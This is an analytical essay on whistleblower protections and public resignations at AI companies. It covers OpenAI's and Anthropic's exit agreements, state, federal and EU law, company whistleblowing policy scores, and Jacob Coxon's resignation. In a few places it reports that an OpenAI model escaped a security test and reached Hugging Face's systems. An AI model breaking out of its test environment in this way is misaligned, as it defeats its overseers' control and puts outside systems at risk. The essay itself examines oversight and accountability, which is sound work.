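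In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the SEC, the US securities regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to report possible violations and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The allegation was more serious than Vox's story in one respect, because an SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations of securities law to the agency, while a contract that stops staff from criticising their employer in a newspaper may be legal.

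Anthropic also included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 on the internet forum LessWrong, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, accused the company of using such terms. McCandlish wrote that their routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing them since 1 June, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

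Offering severance pay in exchange for silence is milder than threatening to take away shares somebody has already earned. But Anthropic began removing the terms only after the OpenAI scandal, and publicly acknowledged them only after an accusation. The company was less open about its own contracts than about the dangers of AI.

### Meta's case against a former executive

OpenAI backed down within a week, but Meta has enforced its non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of global public policy. After she published the memoir *Careless People* in March 2025, Meta argued that she had broken the agreement, which she signed when she left. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. In 2026 her lawyer said that he could not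 promote the book either.

The memoir became a bestseller anyway, perhaps partly because of the order. It is mostly about Facebook's leaders and their dealings with governments, so the case is evidence of how far such a contract can reach, not of a suppressed warning about AI. Meta has also warned much less about AI than Anthropic or OpenAI, so companies evidently restrict their critics whether or not they warn about its dangers.

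### Who approves the research

In December 2025, *Wired* reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left that year. Its sources thought the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said the team's work covered disruption as well as benefits.

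OpenAI's reported reluctance to publish research that supported predictions of mass unemployment suggests that it expected such findings to do more harm than good. If those predictions help to sell AI, as some critics argue, the company had little reason to hold the research back. This is modest evidence, because the reports come from a few mostly unnamed people, and researchers often disagree with managers about what is worth publishing. OpenAI has since discussed job losses in the document that proposed a public wealth fund, but there it could present its own remedy alongside the problem.

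The reported limits at Google DeepMind were more about competitors. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former researchers, described a stricter approval process and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher said the company had stopped a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with a competitor's. Another said it had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and Google DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

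It is easy for a company to defend delaying a paper that explains a new training method competitors would copy. It is harder to defend delaying one that shows the company's product is less safe than competing products, because customers need that information while they are still using the product. The same approval process can delay both kinds of paper, and outsiders see only the papers that are approved.

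### Danger that breaks no law

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. This works for a nurse who reports false bills, because fraud is a crime. It works less well for employees of AI companies, because few laws limit what a company may build or how carefully it must test.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in whistleblower protection with the OpenAI model that escaped from a security test and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when they come from government employees. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations.

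California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, its whistleblower clauses protect a covered employee who tells the authorities that her company has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has largely copied the whistleblower clauses in its own law, SB 315.

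California's whistleblower law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who expected a model to help criminals shut down a hospital, with perhaps 20 deaths, would not meet that threshold. She would also have to be a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A contractor, or a programmer on another team who noticed the same problem, would not qualify. In *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, Khalid (2026) reports that internet freedom advocates consider the law too watered down to protect whistleblowers effectively.

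SB 53 could still help the engineer whose company skipped a test. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the company promised the test in its framework, skipping it breaks the law, and she can report that without proving that anyone was in danger. Employees therefore have more legal protection when a company's promises are precise, and this gives companies a reason to keep them vague. The law protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them, but not to the press.

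An employee who loses her job after complaining must also show why she lost it. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the launch of an erotic feature in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the firing. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages remaining employees. SB 53 helps a little. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, once a covered employee has shown that retaliation probably played a part, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons. A court can also make the company pay her legal fees.

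#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to people who work for AI companies. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and would not have to identify a broken law or predict 50 deaths. The bill covers current and former employees and contractors, and would stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Unlike the SEC's programme, it offers no rewards.

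Senator Chuck Grassley has tried several ways to get the bill through Congress. It is before the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups have sent the chairman a letter supporting it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

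Other federal proposals might replace the state protections. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers but override some state laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Employees would gain from such a law if it used Grassley's standard, but could lose if Congress kept California's high threshold or weakened the protection to get a deal.

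Securities law may already help some AI company employees. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected its employees if they report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. An employee who knew that Anthropic had misled investors about its safety tests could rely on that law even if the tests were voluntary. OpenAI's employees don't yet have this protection because their company is private. However, another law protects people who report securities violations directly to the SEC.

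#### Europe

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. Neglecting a danger can therefore be illegal in Europe when it would be legal in most of the United States, so an employee who reports it is more likely to be treated as reporting a violation. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel through which people can report violations anonymously and then exchange messages with officials.

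The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, including those who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but she probably could not use the directive to get her job back from a Californian employer.

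### What the companies' own policies offer

Employees depend on their company's policy where the law is weak. The Future of Life Institute rated nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, scoring each from 0 to 10 and giving 0 wherever it found no information. The governance grades in the last column come from the institute's outside experts, who also considered each company's legal structure and its treatment of people who had spoken up.

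| Company | Full policy public? | Average | Channels | Protection | Investigation | AI-specific terms | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 10 | B |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 | C- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | C |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 | D+ |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D- |
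| Mistral | No | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |

The top three companies are closer on paper than their governance grades suggest. Google's score relies heavily on what it told the institute in a survey, because it doesn't publish its policy. The low scores may partly reflect a lack of disclosure, since a company with a decent private policy could still get 0.

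Anthropic got full marks for anonymous two-way reporting, which lets investigators ask an anonymous employee further questions. OpenAI got 0, so its employees would find it harder to answer questions while staying anonymous. OpenAI got full marks, and Anthropic got 0, for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives and for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days. Without a separate channel, an Anthropic employee with a complaint about her chief executive might have trouble finding the right person to tell.

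In its survey, the institute asked whether each company's policy explicitly covered misleading statements to outsiders about what AI can do, or gaps between public claims and internal practice. OpenAI selected the other four kinds of concern on the list but not this one. It scored 2 out of 10 on the related point, while Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10. An OpenAI employee who thought a public warning was exaggerated, or a reassurance false, would have no clear promise of protection unless the statement also broke a law or another company rule.

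OpenAI also told the institute that its confidentiality terms could still prevent some public disclosures, though not reports inside the company or to regulators. An OpenAI engineer could therefore report a skipped test to a government agency, but might still break her contract by telling a newspaper. The company said it had no non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones.

Meta is writing new rules for how staff report catastrophic risks. Staff will be able to report anonymously, but the reports will eventually reach an internal governance body, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer will therefore be among those who receive any complaint that he ignored a danger.

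A company may not follow its written policy. The institute's experts found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, because of the Wynn-Williams case. A Google DeepMind engineer has claimed in a British employment tribunal that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his claim.

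No company got any points for measuring whether its whistleblowing system works, for example by counting retaliation complaints or asking people who had used it if they were satisfied. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish yearly whistleblowing figures. The institute suggests that AI companies survey their staff anonymously and aim for at least 70 per cent to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the nine companies has published such a result.

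### What a company may fairly keep secret

Some secrecy protects more than a company's reputation. A laboratory may spend years finding a training method that an engineer could explain to a competitor in ten minutes. A description of how it guards its model weights would help a thief steal them. Most of the software flaws that Mythos found were still unfixed when Anthropic announced them, so an employee who published the list to prove that the danger was real would have helped attackers exploit them. Staff who expect their colleagues to leak may also stop writing down their doubts, which would damage the safety culture that whistleblowers want to protect.

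These reasons mostly justify keeping the details secret. Disclosing that a company promised to run a test and didn't run it would not help anyone copy a model or break into a bank. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation reproduce a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage.

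How much an employee may reveal should also depend on whom they tell. A regulator may need the full test results and can keep them private, while the public often needs to know only that a model failed and the company released it anyway. American trade secrets law already allows people to disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. Extending that exception to substantial and specific dangers would let an engineer explain a lawful but dangerous decision to someone who could check it.

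Employees will sometimes be wrong. An engineer may see one alarming test and not know that another team has already fixed the problem, and a public accusation could unfairly damage the company, especially if its shares are publicly traded. Taking the concern to a regulator first reduces this risk. But a regulator may not be much help if it can't delay a launch or has no staff who understand the test, which is why the signatories of the letter wanted to keep the right to go public if everything else failed.

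The hardest cases are those where information about the danger is also a trade secret. An engineer who believed that Anthropic was understating how fast its AI was improving could hardly explain why without revealing the evidence that the company redacted from METR's review. An outside body could read that evidence and publish only its conclusion, but it would need a right of access that the company could not withdraw and the freedom to publish even if the company disliked the result.

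## When employees resign and speak

When a chief executive warns that AI could kill everyone, critics can reply that he has a financial interest in the company. That objection is harder to make against a researcher who gives the same warning as he resigns and gives up his shares. Public resignations can therefore help test whether such warnings are commercially motivated, though they mainly provide evidence about the motives of the person resigning.

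### Coxon's seven posts

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026, working on pretraining at both. On the evening of 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

Coxon expected people to see his warning as advertising. In a post reprinted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but told him in private that they were afraid.

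If Coxon is right, the companies' leaders believe their warnings and tone them down. But he named no executive and described no particular conversation, so outsiders can't check this. Leaders may also have reasons to sound frightened in front of staff, perhaps to convince them that the work is urgent. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) complains that he spoke like an executive when he was a junior employee. The complaint is fair for his few months at Anthropic, but he must have heard many senior colleagues talk in three years at two laboratories.

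The other posts criticised the race more than any particular decision. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Coxon's view that Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt it had to get there first. Coxon thought fixing this might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked other researchers to consider speaking up.

The thread had more than 115 million views by the next day and 169 million by 13 September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's 2024 resignation post had 6.1 million. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of people who saw each post may be lower.

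Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered more than the argument, because most Americans had turned against data centres earlier that year. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) also points to the recent escape of OpenAI's models from a test, which gave people a concrete example of AI going wrong. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

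### What Coxon gave up

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any shares vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Giving up shares can be a costly signal, an act that would not pay someone whose message was false. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic had promised Coxon $4 million in shares over four years, with the first $500,000 vesting after six months. Staying two more months would have earned him that $500,000 on top of his salary. A researcher who thought the talk of extinction was a sales pitch would probably have waited.

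Some of his critics dispute that he stayed four months. Townhall quotes a journalist who concluded, partly from a photograph taken at a conference on 8 July, that Coxon had spent less than two months at Anthropic. paddo says he stayed four months but also cites a report that he joined in July, and they can't both be right. If he joined in July, he was about four months from vesting, and waiting would have earned him $125,000 a month in the same example, which is still a strong reason to stay. The dispute matters more for how much he could have learned about Anthropic than for whether he made a sacrifice.

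The signal has two other weaknesses. First, Coxon lost the shares because he left, and would have lost them even if he had said nothing. Second, the loss shows that he badly wanted to leave, but someone who was exhausted or disliked their manager could have left and lost them too.

He also still owned shares in OpenAI, so his post could have made him richer if talk of extinction makes AI companies look more valuable. But the temporary ban he suggested would probably have wiped out much of the shares' value. Calling OpenAI irresponsible and proposing to stop its main work would be a strange way to raise its share price, so his shares are only a small reason to doubt him.

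Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Admitting that he had not seen this makes him more believable, since someone inventing a scandal would have claimed to have seen one. But it also means that his charge that Anthropic was not acting responsibly rests on a prediction and on his view that no company should be in this race.

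### The charge of coordination

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the year before, suspected that others had organised the resignation. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter by amuse on X that sides with Sacks, gives the timeline. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive about Coxon at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes before his first post. Within about 15 minutes of that post, three people from groups that campaign on AI risk had shared it, including Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project.

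The early article shows that Coxon had briefed the newspaper in advance, which is normal for anyone who wants publicity. The newsletter also notes that a fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn recommended more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025, and that Tallinn had led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. It concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

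A later report damaged Coxon's credibility more. When Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on going public, he said, "Not at all." Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that the news site Pirate Wires then found that a communications firm had been helping arrange his media appearances, and saw an email in which the firm tried to book an interview for 9 September. In the *Journal*'s profile, published by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said he had decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. He may have thought Fox was asking about his decision to leave, but if not, his answer was misleading.

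None of this supports the idea that Anthropic was advertising. The people who helped Coxon wanted strict rules for AI, and he was calling for a halt to the work that investors were paying Anthropic to do. Tallinn's two roles conflict, because a ban would probably reduce the value of his investment. A freeze would stop the growth that the leading companies' valuations depend on, though a critic could still argue that it would protect them from competitors.

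In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" but considers Coxon sincere. His judgment of Coxon's sincerity is useful because he disagrees with Coxon about the danger. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing and that human bottlenecks will slow down AI that improves itself.

### Colleagues who agreed

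Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the first post. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

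Coxon was talking about the years up to 2030 and Hubinger about the ten years up to 2036, so Hubinger's figure does not confirm Coxon's deadline, although commentators often treat it as confirmation. The 10 per cent is also Hubinger's personal judgement, and he published no calculation that others could check.

The other support was less broad than it first seemed. Lichtenberg counts Samuel Marks and Joe Benton as Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". But Benton had left Anthropic for METR in late August, according to the *Journal*'s profile, and had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon at school. paddo lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the people who answered Coxon, but the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* dates Pachocki's warning to the day before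 Coxon's post. The warning is better evidence of what he believed because he was not reacting to a widely read post.

These replies are good evidence that fear of extinction is common among senior researchers, as Coxon had said. They are much weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because the researchers work together and read the same forecasts. Lambert says people at the laboratories, Anthropic especially, operate with "a religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. He admits they have also forecast AI's abilities better than he has.

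### How a company absorbs criticism

Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the whole industry, rather than Anthropic in particular, for moving too fast.

Coxon wrote in his first post that neither company was acting responsibly, so Amodei's summary is too generous to Anthropic. The summary has some basis in what Coxon told reporters. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of the *Journal*'s first article, reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. But he had also concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

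Amodei, who heads one of the companies Coxon accused, agreed about the danger but proposed a milder remedy. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote in his essay on pacing, published the same day as the CNN interview, that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

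A company that had always denied the danger could not have responded like this. If a cigarette company's scientist had resigned in 1960 saying that smoking kills, the company would have had to contradict him or abandon its public position. Anthropic had been saying for years that AI might be catastrophic and that it had to take part because of careless competitors. Coxon agreed about the danger but rejected that reason for taking part. By loudly agreeing about the danger, the company could make a serious disagreement look minor.

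His colleagues' replies may have helped Anthropic too. Most employers would not want a senior employee to announce that their product might kill everyone and that they had no plan to prevent it. Anthropic's researchers could say so and apparently keep their jobs, which makes the company look honest and may attract other worried researchers. This openness has some value, since staff who can speak about danger in public are probably less afraid to raise it at work. But Hubinger was agreeing with a view his chief executive also holds, so his post doesn't show that an employee could as safely reveal that the company had skipped a test.

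The replies included Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan, which was awkward publicity for a company about to sell shares. A sales department would probably not have approved it.

The Associated Press investigation of September 2026, also published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), found that the companies had treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to highlight their own safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed money from investors. The article bases this on the companies' public conduct and on interviews with experts, analysts and former officials. It cites no internal document about how they planned their response. Anthropic had been calling for regulation for years, so it would probably have said at least some of the same things in September without Coxon.

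Serazio thinks a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement. He quotes Coxon's denial but still counts Coxon's fears as part of the sales pitch. The two men don't really contradict each other, because Coxon was denying a motive and Serazio is describing an effect. Coxon knows his own motives better than anyone, but he can't rule out the effect because he doesn't control what an investor concludes from his post. Nobody has shown that the post brought either company a customer or an investor.

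### General and specific disclosures

Many journalists who took Coxon seriously were frustrated by how little he revealed. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or an example of leaders ignoring a warning. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told her that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had disclosed no private information or specific wrongdoing. Coxon also rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

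How a company can respond to a disclosure depends largely on how detailed it is. Suppose an engineer resigns and writes that AI may escape human control. Her company can agree, add that this is why it spends so much on safety, and carry on. If she instead writes that on 3 May the company skipped a test its safety framework required, and released the model the next day, the company can't agree without admitting that it broke a promise and, in California, perhaps the law. Reporters can ask for the test results, and customers learn that the company was careless, which gives them no reason to think its model is powerful.

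Some specific disclosures can still flatter the company. When a company or an employee reveals that a model broke out of its test environment, people learn about the model's abilities as well as the company's mistake. Disclosures about management failures, such as an ignored complaint or a missing test, don't have this benefit for the company.

Other resignations fit this pattern fairly well.

| Person | Left | Gave up | Alleged | Afterwards |
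|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Risked nearly $2 million in vested shares to stay free to criticise | OpenAI could not be trusted to act responsibly as it neared human-level AI | OpenAI dropped the exit terms that threatened former employees' shares |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | His job leading a safeguards research team | Employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most | Anthropic announced no change in response |
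| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Her job as a researcher | Advertising would tempt OpenAI to exploit what users confide to ChatGPT | OpenAI went ahead with its advertising test |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Unvested shares | Both companies were racing towards AI they might not control | Amodei agreed with much of it and proposed a milder remedy |

Kokotajlo's sacrifice was the clearest signal of sincerity among the four. He could have protected his shares by promising not to criticise OpenAI when he left, but he risked them so that he could speak freely. He also brought about the most definite change. OpenAI gave way after a journalist published the terms of its exit agreement, not because of his general fears about AI. The company could not present those terms as an industry-wide problem.

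Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023, so some of his shares had probably vested. He planned to study poetry after leaving. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore reports that Sharma's letter said the world was "in peril" from several crises at once, and calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma also complained about pressure at Anthropic, but he did not say who had applied it or what anyone had set aside because of it, so the company had nothing definite to answer.

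Hitzig criticised a specific business decision, OpenAI's use of advertising in ChatGPT. In a *New York Times* essay, she wrote that people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, and that advertising could give OpenAI a reason to use those confidences to manipulate them. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules but feared what would come later, so she too was making a prediction. A specific criticism like hers is harder to use as publicity, because nobody thinks more highly of a chatbot for carrying advertising. But a company can still ignore such criticism, and OpenAI kept the advertising.

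Coxon may have kept his warning general because of confidentiality. Confidentiality agreements cover unpublished facts but not general fears, so they push people towards the warnings that companies can most easily absorb. But he may also have had nothing specific to reveal about Anthropic. When *Wired* asked him whether the company was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." Forlini suggests that a warning without details may at least make it easier for others to speak, because they won't feel that they have to prove something first.

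### Those who stay or leave quietly

Public resignations are a poor guide to what most employees think. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers might lose 100 in a year, three of whom post warnings about extinction. Newspapers would print the same three stories whether only those three were frightened or 57 others were too but kept quiet because of their contracts, their next employer or their dislike of attention.

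Silence can also hide disagreement with the warnings. A researcher who leaves because she thinks talk of extinction is nonsense has a much less dramatic story, so she is unlikely to get an exclusive in the *Wall Street Journal*. Among those who stay, some think the danger is small, some want their shares, and some, like Hubinger, are afraid and believe they can help. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the leading laboratories shares Coxon's views, but isn't sure it is a majority.

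Coxon says he was already concerned about superintelligence before September 2026 but assumed that governments would slow things down if necessary. Until then, his silence could easily have been mistaken for a lack of concern. A former colleague at OpenAI told the *Journal* that he had been a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. He had also kept working on pretraining after a friend tried to persuade him to give it up because it might be dangerous.

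The people who do speak may also have something to promote. Landymore remarks that some use their resignation letters to clear themselves of blame or to advertise a new company that promises to be safer. That suspicion doesn't fit Sharma well, since he was leaving for poetry, and little supports it in Coxon's case, since he said he was leaving the industry.

Tom Cunningham complained that OpenAI was drawing its economists into advocacy, a more specific complaint than Sharma's or Coxon's. But he made it in an internal message, and the public learned of it only because reporters found out. Other employees have probably left with similar complaints that reporters never heard about. If so, the public hears too little about what managers did compared with the general danger, which companies already discuss freely.
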